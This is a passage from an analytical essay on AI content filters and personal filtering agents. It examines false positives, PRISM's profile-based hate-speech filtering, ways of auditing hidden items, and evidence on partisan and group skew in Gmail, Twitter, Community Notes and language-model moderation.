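Someone who only wants to measure a finished filter faces the same gap. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant returns to court only after granting bail. The released defendants aren't a random sample, because judges release people they trust, sometimes for unrecorded reasons. A program that predicts well for them may therefore predict badly for defendants who were refused bail.

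The researchers proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released. The program then refuses bail to the riskiest of these until it is as strict as a second, stricter judge. The researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. A company could similarly run a strict spam filter on the mail that a looser one lets through, to see how much good mail the strict one would hide, but it would learn nothing about good mail that both filters hide.

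*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how D'Amour encountered this problem while advising a company that made small loans. If his program would have refused a loan that the staff had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid, but if it would have approved a loan that the staff had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

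D'Amour explains a newer result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a randomised trial can reveal the difference in errors between two systems even though it can't reveal all the errors of either. Suppose a company randomly assigns its users to filter A or filter B and asks them to rate what they see. For every 1,000 items that arrive, users of A see 900 they want and users of B see 880. Since the incoming items are alike on average, B must be hiding about 20 more wanted items per 1,000, but the trial can't show how many wanted items both filters hide.

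D'Amour also points out that the two kinds of error can hurt different people. A bad loan costs the lender money, while refusing a good borrower mainly hurts the borrower. Similarly, when a filter hides a wanted message, the user and the sender bear the loss, not the filter's maker.

### PRISM, a filter that learns from complaints

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built PRISM, which filters hateful comments using a "sensitivity profile" for each user. The profile covers ten dimensions, including insult, dehumanisation and violence. Each dimension has a threshold, which is low if the user tolerates little, and a weight, which is high if the comments the user has seen vary a lot in severity. A new user starts with the population's median values. A confidence score, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100 items, determines how far PRISM relies on the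 user's own history.

When a comment arrives, a manager agent picks one to three expert agents to assess it. A "sociologist" looks for attacks on groups, a "linguist" for insults and aggressive language, and a "psychologist" for threats and likely distress. The experts are language models with different instructions. The manager gives each one the user's profile in numbers and words. For example, it describes a threshold below 0.15 as "extremely sensitive". If the experts disagree, the manager can call on a "ghost" agent that judges the comment as the user might. A synthesis agent then makes the final decision.

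The researchers tested PRISM on Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset in which 7,912 people labelled 39,565 social media comments. The dataset keeps each person's labels, so the researchers could treat individual annotators as users who disagree about what is hateful. They built profiles for 100 annotators, ranging from very strict to very lenient, and used 1,702 items for the test.

| | Annotator found it hateful | Annotator found it neutral |
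|---|---|---|
| **PRISM hides it** | 750 | 311 |
| **PRISM shows it** | 2 | 639 |

PRISM hid all but two of the 752 hateful items, a recall of 99.7%, but it also hid 311 of the 950 neutral ones, a false positive rate of 33%. The paper's results table gives a precision of 85.2%, which averages the share of hidden items that were hateful (70.7%) and the share of shown items that were neutral (99.7%). A user who wants to know how much of the hidden material deserved hiding needs the 70.7%, which Gajewska and colleagues give in their text.

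PRISM scored 81.5% on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over hateful and neutral items. A single filter shared by all users scored 61.8%. In another team's tests on the same dataset, BERTweet, an ordinary classifier with no user profiles, scored 80.5%. PRISM and BERTweet were tested in different set-ups, but their scores suggest that much of PRISM's lead over the shared filter came from that filter being weak.

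Even the 81.5% figure may be too high, because the main test may have partly used labels that had already shaped PRISM's profiles. The 100 annotators each labelled between 10 and 25 comments, and the test had 1,702 items, or about 17 per annotator, which is roughly as many as they had labelled in total. The researchers describe holding labels back only for a later experiment.

In the test, 44% of the items were hateful, far more than in most feeds. With the same error rates in a feed of 1,000 posts, 50 of them hateful, PRISM would hide nearly all 50 and about 311 of the other 950, so about 14% of the hidden posts would be hateful. Neutral comments in a hate speech dataset are harder to judge than ordinary posts about holidays or football, so in a real feed PRISM should wrongly hide a smaller share of harmless posts, and a larger share of what it hides should be hateful.

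The assumption that 5% of posts are hateful is not obviously too low. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2023) describes a browser extension study on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in which a classifier marked 6.6% of the displayed content as toxic. At that rate, PRISM's precision would be about 18%. On Nextdoor, offensive posts made up only about one in 1,700 post views before the second trial. With the same error rates, PRISM would hide more than 500 acceptable posts there for each offensive one it hid.

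### Is exposure worse than over-filtering?

Gajewska and colleagues defend the false positives as a deliberate choice. They argue that seeing harmful content is usually worse for a user than the inconvenience of "occasionally overcautious filtering". Wrongly filtering a third of neutral items is more than occasional, but the argument could still be right if the difference in harm is large enough.

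In the feed of 1,000 posts, PRISM would hide about six acceptable posts for each hateful one, so it would do more good than harm only if seeing one hateful post were worse than losing six acceptable ones. Someone who receives threats might accept that exchange, particularly if most of the lost posts are trivial. For email, most people seem to have the opposite preference. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, write that users care much more about not losing good mail than about receiving a few spam messages.

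The six-to-one comparison also favors PRISM because it compares PRISM only with having no filter. A slightly less strict PRISM might have missed 20 hateful items instead of two but shown many more of the 311 neutral ones. Gajewska and colleagues don't report results at other settings, so we can't tell how many more neutral items PRISM hid to catch the last few hateful ones.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen users a browser extension that hid posts and comments above a set level of toxicity. They followed 664 people for six weeks, some during the 2024 American election campaign and some at another time. To their surprise, filtering made mental health worse on an index that includes a standard anxiety questionnaire. The extension used the same threshold for everyone, so a filter that adapts to the user could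 do better, and some people may have benefited even though the average result was worse. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that hiding more toxic material will usually leave people better off.

People's behavior on a platform is a poor guide to whether filtering helps them. In the 2023 browser trial, people who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and wrote less toxic posts themselves. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues caution that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare, partly because toxicity makes people curious. In the second Nextdoor trial, a filter cut views of offensive posts by 95% for 50,000 users, yet Grüning and Katsaros found almost no change in how much people visited, read or wrote. They didn't measure well-being. The lack of change is also less surprising because users rarely saw offensive posts even without the filter.

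### How complaints tighten PRISM

PRISM's thresholds move when users flag comments, or see them and don't flag them. If a user flags a comment, the program goes through the dimensions one by one. Wherever the comment's severity *s* is below the user's threshold *t*, the program lowers the threshold:

new *t* = (1 − *α*)*t* + *αs*.

The learning rate *α* starts near 0.3 and settles at 0.1 after 100 items. If an established user with a threshold of 0.50 for insults flags five comments with a severity of 0.30, her threshold falls to 0.48, 0.46, 0.45, 0.43 and finally about 0.42. If these were the first five comments a new user rated, her threshold would drop to about 0.34.

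PRISM raises the threshold only when it shows the user a comment whose severity exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 and she doesn't flag the comment. At a threshold of 0.42, the comment would need a severity above 0.52, and a working filter seldom shows such comments. Six unflagged comments with a severity of 0.60 would undo her five flags, but only if she saw them. She can easily make the filter stricter by flagging comments, but she has no equally easy way to make it more lenient.

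The rule can also make PRISM stricter on dimensions unrelated to the complaint. Suppose the five insulting comments contain no violence and score 0 for it. Since 0 is below her threshold for violence, each flag lowers that threshold by a tenth. After five flags, it has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.30, which makes PRISM much stricter about violence.

This drift follows from the published rule, but Gajewska and colleagues did not observe it in use. It could be slowed by PRISM's use of a combined score, which lets a comment through even if it exceeds the threshold for insults, as long as it scores low on everything else. If the user leaves that comment unflagged, her threshold for insults may rise. She may also scroll past nasty comments without bothering to flag them, which PRISM would treat as tolerance.

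The researchers' test of PRISM's learning could not have revealed the drift. They built each profile from 2 to 22 of an annotator's labels and tested it on the rest. The annotators had labelled every comment, so PRISM received labels even for comments it would have hidden from a real user. A fairer test would use the same dataset but withhold a label whenever the current profile would hide the comment.

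### Checking what the filter hid

The remedy that follows most directly from apple tasting is to release a random sample of hidden items and ask the user about them. The number of items she would have to check, *n*, depends on the share *q* of hidden items that are mistakes and on the margin of error *m* she will accept. For the usual 95% confidence,

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*².

If about 10% of hidden items are mistakes, a user who wants to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence needs to check about 385 hidden items (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). If she checks one a day, that takes more than a year, and about 346 of the 385 would be items she had asked not to see.

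A rougher estimate takes far fewer checks. If she checks 29 randomly chosen items and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% are wrong. But either sample measures only the filter's overall error rate, so she could easily miss one bad rule among ten. A company could pool checks from thousands of users and reach 385 in minutes, but the average might not fit any particular user.

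The agent can release different kinds of hidden items at different rates. It might show one in 20 of the mildly annoying items and one in 500 of the suspected scams, then count each released item as 20 or 500 items. This works only if every hidden item has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes that condition as rarely reasonable when people make the decisions, because some cases seem too obvious to let through. If an agent never releases suspected scams, reweighting the items it does release cannot show how many of those suspected scams were real fraud alerts from the user's bank.

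According to the abstract of *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), the best policy in a simple version of the problem accepts more cases at first and becomes stricter as labels accumulate. In its first weeks, an agent could similarly check its filtering by showing users many of the items it would otherwise hide, and then show fewer later. It should probably never stop checking, since people's interests change.

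Microsoft collected such judgments on messages whether or not they reached the inbox. Its Hotmail Feedback Loop, which Yih and colleagues used to train spam filters, polled more than 100,000 volunteers every day. Each volunteer received a special copy of a message addressed to them and labelled it as good or spam. The filter might have put the original in the inbox, moved it to the junk folder, or deleted it before it arrived.

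Yih and colleagues estimated that very roughly 3% of the volunteers' labels were errors, including some that marked viruses or phishing messages as good. If people mislabel 3% of items in each direction, a true error share of 10% will be measured as 12.4%, a distortion nearly as large as the margin of error that 385 checks would give. Recipients also disagreed about some identical messages, which a fifth, half or four-fifths of them labeled "spam", and there was often no way to tell whether anyone had made a mistake.

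A less intrusive option is for the agent to send a weekly digest of hidden items, with the sender and subject of each, and let the user restore any she wants. She could spot a friend's name in seconds, but a one-line summary might repeat the misjudgement that led the agent to hide the item, and a list of abusive messages can be unpleasant to read. A long list also takes effort to check. In interviews for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), participants switched back and forth between their filter settings and their feeds to see what had changed. One watched a post disappear and couldn't work out why. The same person said that the more effort they put into curating a feed, the more it irritated them to still see unwanted posts.

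The agent could make hidden items quicker to check by listing the ones it was least sure about first. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting Gmail's spam folder by score for this reason, but worried that spammers would use the order to test their messages. This is less of a risk for an agent that follows one person's private rules, unless many people use the same model with similar instructions.

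Outside auditors could do some of the checking. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes comparing a platform's filtered feed with a baseline based on the user's own choices, to see whether the filtering would change the user's decisions. The auditor could run the filter but not inspect its workings, and would not need private information about users. That protects privacy, but for a personal agent that information includes the user's instructions, which determine whether hiding an item was a mistake. An auditor could use invented users and posts to test whether the agent tends to over-filter, but would have to ask a particular person whether it hid something they wanted.

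## Do filters treat viewpoints and groups unequally?

A filter can hide more of one group's messages than another's even if it makes mistakes at the same rate for both, because one group may send more of what the user asked it to hide. Arguments about biased filters usually start from such a difference, but the difference alone doesn't show that the filter is biased.

Suppose a user tells her agent to hide insults, and groups A and B each send her 1,000 items. Insults make up 10% of A's items and 5% of B's. The agent has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for both groups. The table shows the results at these rates and when the false positive rate doubles for only one group.

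| | Insults hidden | Other items hidden | Total hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 18 | 108 | 83% |
| Group B | 45 | 19 | 64 | 70% |
| Group A, false positive rate 4% | 90 | 36 | 126 | 71% |
| Group B, false positive rate 4% | 45 | 38 | 83 | 54% |

With equal error rates, the agent hides 108 of A's items and 64 of B's. This difference isn't viewpoint skew, which means a higher error rate for some opinions or groups. If the false positive rate doubles for B alone, B loses 38 harmless items and A loses 18, but the agent still hides fewer of B's items in total, so someone comparing totals would wrongly conclude that it treats A worse. If the rate doubles for A alone instead, the agent hides 126 of A's items. It would hide about as many with equal error rates if 12% of A's items were insults, so the totals alone aren't enough to tell whether the agent is skewed.

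Precision can mislead too. With equal error rates, 30% of what the agent hides from B is harmless, against 17% for A, because B sends fewer insults. A user who counted only the mistakes among her hidden items would wrongly conclude that the agent was unfair to B. If she also counted the harmless items it showed her, she would find that it hid 18 of A's 900 harmless items and 19 of B's 950, or 2% of each.

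Filters can also differ in recall, the share of abuse they catch, from one group to another. If an agent catches 90% of the insults aimed at one party's voters but 60% of those aimed at the other's, the second group sees more abuse, even if the agent never hides a harmless post.

### The dispute over Gmail

Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends their campaign mail to spam. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested this during the 2020 American election in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. They opened 102 new accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for mail from 236 candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between July and November.

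In the 66 accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook sent more Democratic mail (95.8%) than Republican mail (75.4%) to spam. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail.

Whether these are unequal errors depends on what counts as wanted mail. If signing up for a list shows that someone wants it, every campaign email in the spam folder was a false positive, and Gmail's false positive rate was eight times as high for Republican campaigns as for Democratic ones. But Google counts as spam any mail the recipient doesn't want, and people tire of lists they have joined. The accounts had no real owners, so no one could say whether the emails were wanted.

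Iqbal and colleagues also tried to compare similar emails from the two parties. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely an email was to come from one party or the other, based on features such as length, reading difficulty, capital letters and number of links. Then they paired Republican and Democratic emails with nearly equal estimates. They did the same using words typical of various campaign topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every set of pairs.

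That rules out some innocent explanations but not the most plausible one, which is that the filters learned from voters who marked some campaigns' mail as spam. The researchers accept that this may have happened. They couldn't pair emails by the sender's reputation, which includes how often earlier recipients had complained. Gmail also put a larger share of each party's mail in spam in weeks when that party sent more.

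But the same campaigns wrote to users of all three services, so the campaigns' behaviour alone can't explain why Gmail was harsher on Republicans while Outlook and Yahoo were harsher on Democrats. The services' filters must have weighted the evidence differently or learned from different users.

In the remaining accounts, the researchers imitated users who react to their mail. Reading every email made almost no difference, but moving mail between folders changed Gmail's behaviour a great deal. The table shows the results after five rounds.

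| What the Gmail account did | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

After a Gmail user moved campaign mail from the spam folder to the inbox, nearly all campaign mail from both parties soon reached the inbox. Each action was tested on only four accounts per service, but the effect is too large to be chance. In Outlook, the same action had little effect, lowering the share of mail in spam by 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 for Republicans.

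The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the committee's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September that year. A federal judge dismissed the case and called the claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). The Federal Election Commission also dismissed a Republican complaint.

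In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The judges reasoned that Google provides filtering as a service to Gmail's users, and the committee was not one of them. They added that giving Google a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. They did not decide whether the filter was biased, so the ruling is little evidence of the filter's error rates.

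Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, argues that the evidence of partisan bias was never credible and that the filter probably caught Republican mail because it looked like spam. That may well be true, but a voter who wants fundraising emails that look like spam still misses them.

### The donation links

The dispute revived in August 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to Google's parent company. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) warned that partisan treatment of comparable messages might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices, and that the agency might investigate. He relied on press reports, public comments and the pending lawsuit, and offered no measurements. Accounts from a year later, in the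 Inquirer and elsewhere, mention no case by the agency.

Google responded that year that its filters look at signals such as whether users mark an email as spam, and "apply equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology". Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, quotes the statement to dispute it.

The press reports came from Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. According to Townhall, the firm sent two versions of an email that differed only in whether the donation link went to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, or ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Gmail put a warning on the WinRed version and sent it to spam, but delivered the ActBlue version to the inbox. Changing only the link makes this a cleaner test than comparing similar emails. It shows that Gmail treated the emails differently because of the link, but not why Gmail flagged the WinRed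 link.

Krebs (2025), a journalist who covers computer security, reported a non-political reason. Experts who track spam told him that WinRed's mailings used much spammier methods than ActBlue's. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* cites his figures for late July 2025, when emails with WinRed links hit spam traps about four times as often as those with ActBlue links. A spam trap is an address that no real person uses, so mail sent there suggests the sender never asked permission.

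Krebs's explanation and the Republican complaint are compatible. Many campaigns share the WinRed link, so a filter that treats the link as a sign of spam will flag a careful campaign's mail because of what careless ones have done. A voter who signed up for the careful campaign's mail misses it, while a voter who signed up for similar mail with an ActBlue link does not. The filter applies the same neutral signal to everybody but has a higher false positive rate for one side, which Google's statement that its filters apply equally doesn't address.

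*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports on a study by two economists, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell. They found that first-time WinRed donations were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo from 30 June to 15 September 2025, the day Google stopped using a popular spam blocklist that had wrongly flagged the fundraising emails. Including an earlier episode on Outlook, they estimated that Republicans missed 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is more than $800 per donation, so the total presumably includes what those donors would have given later.

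Missing donations are in one way better evidence of false positives than a count of emails in spam, because someone who would have given money probably wanted the email. The estimate would need a matching figure for ActBlue to show skew. Donations fell on all three services at once, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as a blocklist or WinRed's own methods, more than the politics of Google's staff.

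On 8 September 2026, Google began a programme that offers political campaigns a way to improve their chances of reaching the inbox. Senders who pass identity checks can become "verified" if recipients mark no more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Despite that headline, verified mail still goes through the filters and has no guaranteed place in the inbox, according to Cocito (2026) in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from the campaign software company NGP VAN.

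The 0.3% limit is the same for both parties, but it may not equalise their error rates, because people may complain more readily about emails from a party they dislike. A Democratic strategist quoted by the Inquirer expects the programme to flood Gmail users with unwanted appeals, which would mean fewer false positives but more false negatives.

### When a neutral rule has unequal results

Twitter suspended pro-Trump users more often than pro-Biden users after the 2020 election, but differences in what they had posted, rather than bias, could explain the gap. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. The study covered 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Trump and half one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6%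 of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The researchers had also recorded what these people shared in the month before the election. The Trump group had posted four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated the 60 sites, and a conservative might reasonably distrust their ratings. So the researchers also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties, and got much the same result.

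This comes close to a standard that both sides could accept, but it applies to news sites, not to suspensions. The study therefore shows that a politically neutral policy against misinformation could have produced a large gap. It doesn't show whether Twitter suspended one side's innocent users more often, and the researchers say they can't rule out some bias. One of them, David Rand, adds that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

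In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) judged individual posts using X's Community Notes, which users write to explain why a post is misleading. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Of the 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 19,569 met that standard. 70% of those were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more overall.

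Notes on Republicans' posts passed more often than notes on Democrats' posts (10.4% against 6.8%). This is evidence against the explanation that people proposed more notes about Republicans out of hostility, because notes written out of spite should seldom win over the other side. The exact ratio is less certain than the direction, because the researchers had to infer each person's politics, mainly from the accounts that person followed. Two simpler ways of inferring them gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

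An agent told to "hide misleading posts" would therefore probably have hidden more Republican posts on X in those years even if it had made no mistakes. But that wouldn't justify hiding accurate Republican posts more often than accurate Democratic ones. To find out whether an agent does this, somebody would have to run it on posts that people from both parties agree are accurate.

### Who is speaking, and about whom

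A filter's mistakes can also depend on the writer's dialect or on which groups a post mentions. Older classifiers learned from comments that people had labelled as offensive or acceptable. If the labellers misread a friendly phrase in African American English as rude, the classifier learned to make the same mistake. If most of the training comments with the word "gay" were insults, a classifier could treat the word itself as a sign of an insult and hide a post that said "I'm a gay man looking for a choir."

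*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) cites 2019 research by Sap and colleagues as evidence that filters may penalise speakers of African American English. Language models learn from far more text than the classifiers in that research did, and could in principle interpret the dialect more accurately.

Language models can still treat groups unequally when they judge whether a text is hateful. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked models whether texts were hateful, then added explicit or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity and asked again. Some answers changed, and they changed more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their answers less often, which is a reason to expect fewer such errors from the strongest models of late 2026.

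A flip test doesn't require an agreed definition of hate. If two texts mean the same thing and the rule concerns only meaning, but the filter gives them different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Not every flip is a mistake, however. Many people accept a word from a member of the group it describes but not from an outsider, and a user who feels that way would want her agent to consider who is speaking.

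Telling the model about the reader has mixed effects. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues tested two language models, using five languages and six datasets. They found that geographical cues brought a model's verdicts closer to those of people in that region, but asking it to imitate a person with particular attributes made its verdicts vary. An agent might therefore serve a reader in Lagos better if it knows where she lives, but her own instructions are a better guide than a description of her.

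### How far language models disagree

In the largest of these comparisons, Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Two were moderation services, from OpenAI and Mistral, which are built only to label harmful text. The seventh was Google's Perspective, an older tool that scores comments for toxicity.

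Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and added a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to exclude or hurt the group. The same 7,668 sentences were used for every group, with only the name changed. The groups ranged from races and religions to occupations, political camps and hobbyists, and some of the names were slurs. The systems returned scores between 0 and 1, or scores that the researchers could convert to that scale. The table gives six of the systems' average scores for the same sentences about two groups.

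| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Fasching and Lelkes stress how much the scores differ between systems. For "woke people", the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.526. This probably overstates how much the systems disagree in practice, because they use the scale differently. OpenAI's service seems to flag a sentence once its score passes about 0.40, and Mistral's once it passes 0.629, so a score of 0.417 from OpenAI and 0.943 from Mistral could lead to the same decision.

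Comparing the two groups within one system avoids that difficulty. Mistral's service gave the two groups nearly the same scores. OpenAI's scored the sentences about Christians nearly twice as high as otherwise identical sentences about woke people. A reader who asked her agent to protect her from hateful posts would get quite different results depending on which company's service it used, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

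It is less clear that OpenAI's service was making a mistake, because many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political outlook. All seven systems together show a milder version of the same pattern. Hateful sentences scored 0.82 on average when they were about sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender, but only 0.58 for class, 0.56 for ideology and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. These differences are defensible under a policy modelled on discrimination law, but if a user asked her agent to hide abuse of any group, it would miss a larger share of political and class abuse.

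The general language models also gave a yes-or-no verdict with each score. A consistent model would switch from no to yes at the same score whichever group the sentence was about. The researchers fitted a curve for each group to find that score. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and woke people, 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for sentences with slurs against Black people, although the model often refused to score sentences with slurs. Claude and GPT-4o gave a yes verdict to nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever the score. An agent's maker therefore can't remove this skew by choosing one cut-off score for all groups.

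The part of the experiment closest to a test for false positives used 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones. Positive sentences without slurs scored below 0.02 on average in most systems, and about 0.1 in Mistral's service and Perspective. But Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave 0.957 and GPT-4o gave zero.

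Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for praise of the Klan as false positives. Many readers would call such praise hateful and say that Mistral's service got it right. The study judges scores by what the researchers intended each sentence to be, and people on different sides would not all accept that standard. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, says they are now comparing the systems' verdicts with people's.

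Human judges would help only if the panel were balanced. *xList-Hate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people's verdicts on hate speech vary with their background and group membership, while language models' biases come from their training data and the goals their makers trained them to follow. It lists disagreement between models and persistent bias as still unsolved, so the 2025 findings were not just a temporary fault in a few products.

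These results should apply only partly to filtering agents. The test sentences were in English, followed a template and had no context, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. More importantly, the researchers deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each would apply. A filtering agent is in a similar position when a user writes only "hide hateful posts". If the user explains what she means by "hateful", the models' judgments should differ less.

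Tests of hate speech also reveal little about an agent that picks the news. An agent that picks five stories out of 200 for a morning briefing leaves out 195, few of which break any rule. Its preferences would be hard to see in any single choice. A suitable test would offer the agent pairs of stories that differ only in the party or country involved, and count how often it includes only one of the two.

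### A rule of one's own

A personal agent could reduce skew because it has to satisfy only its user, whereas supporters of different parties may never agree on a platform's definition of abuse. If the user notices that the agent hides jokes about one party and shows jokes about the other, she can change the rule. The best evidence that such corrections can work comes from the Gmail accounts that moved campaign mail out of spam. Outlook's response shows that they work only if the filter adjusts to them.

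She can also give the model more specific instructions. "Hide rude posts about politicians" depends on what the model counts as rude, and the model may be stricter about posts on some politicians than on others. "Hide posts that call a politician a traitor or threaten one" is easier to apply evenly, though it will miss much of what annoys her.

But a personal agent also makes skew harder to find. Suppose it wrongly hides 2% of the acceptable posts from one party and 4% of those from the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, she would need to judge this many acceptable posts from each party:

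*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The count has to include posts that the agent hid, and the user is unlikely to read all of those just to get a statistic.

Comparing feeds with a friend wouldn't help a user much in detecting a skew. Iqbal and colleagues could detect the gap in Gmail's filtering because their accounts all subscribed to the same candidates and began with no history. Two people with personal agents follow different sources and have written different rules. If one of them sees fewer posts from the left, neither can tell whether the cause is her sources, her instructions or the model's skew. The same model may be making the same mistake for a million other users, each of whom sees only one feed.

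Senders are worse off with filtering agents than with platforms. An author can often see that a platform has removed their post, and can appeal, but has no way to know that agents have filtered it out of some strangers' feeds. American courts may not help much either. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that filtering is a service to the recipient. That reasoning would seem to apply even more strongly to an agent that the recipient chose and instructed, although the ruling concerned California law and doesn't bind later courts.

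The company that makes the agent is better placed to check for unequal treatment. Without using private data, it can take a commonly used filtering rule, write thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in party, nationality or dialect, and count how often the agent hides one post and shows the other. People from both sides would still have to judge which decision was wrong in those cases. A user can run a small version of this test by swapping the party names in last week's hidden political posts, having the agent judge them again, and reading the ones it would now show.

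## Who decides what counts as harmful?

If a user's only instruction to her agent is "hide hateful posts", other people decide most of what counts as hateful. She can swap the party names in a post to check whether the agent treats both sides alike, but this test doesn't show whether the agent's standard for hateful posts is right.

### How an instruction gets its meaning

Suppose the agent has to judge a post that reads, "Anyone who still goes to church is an idiot." The user was thinking of racist abuse when she wrote her rule and hadn't considered insults to churchgoers. She can settle this case by adding "including insults about religion" or "but not insults about religion". Her rule is the part of the process she can most easily read and change, but it can't cover every joke, quotation and quarrel she will receive.

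The company that sells the agent will usually put her rule inside a longer prompt, which it sends to the language model with every post. In that prompt, the company might tell the model to show a post when in doubt, or to hide anything that contains an insult. Those two instructions could lead to opposite decisions about the churchgoer post, even with the same rule. If the company keeps its prompt private, the user cannot read or change it.

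The model fills in whatever the rule and the prompt leave open, and the hate speech tests by Fasching and Lelkes showed how differently models do this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that has less to fill in because it receives a written policy along with each post. It returns a verdict and its reasoning. Older classifiers learn only from labelled posts, not from the policy behind the labels, so a new policy requires new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model.

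OpenAI says that the developer always decides which policy gpt-oss-safeguard uses. The developer here is whoever builds the filter, not the user who reads the posts. A developer could use the user's own rule as the policy and show her the model's reasoning, or write its own policy and show her neither the policy nor the reasoning. Since anyone may download and modify the model, a user with the skill and a powerful enough computer could run it herself.

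Even a user who writes her own rule would inherit some of OpenAI's judgement. The company developed the method by rewarding a model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts, so those experts probably influence how it interprets a vague policy. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate, and that its model is slow and expensive to run on everything. In some of its products, small, fast classifiers choose which content goes to a slower model of this kind. If a filtering agent copied that design, the slower model would never apply the user's rule to a post that the small classifier passed over.

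Developers of general-purpose models also publish rules for how the models should behave. The rules typically rank the developer's limits above the instructions of a company that builds on the model, and that company's instructions above the user's. The user can read these rules but can't change them, and she can't tell from them how the model will treat the churchgoer post.

Other judgements come from outside the agent, through shared blocklists and labels. Republican fundraising emails went to spam in 2025 partly because of a blocklist that Gmail's users had not chosen and most had never heard of. Bluesky, a social network, gives its users more control. Anyone can run a labelling service there, which attaches labels such as "rude" to posts or accounts. Subscribers decide whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. They can read what a label is supposed to mean, and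 they can unsubscribe, but they can't change how the service applies the label. Bluesky also attaches its own labels, some of which users can't switch off.

### People disagree about what is hateful

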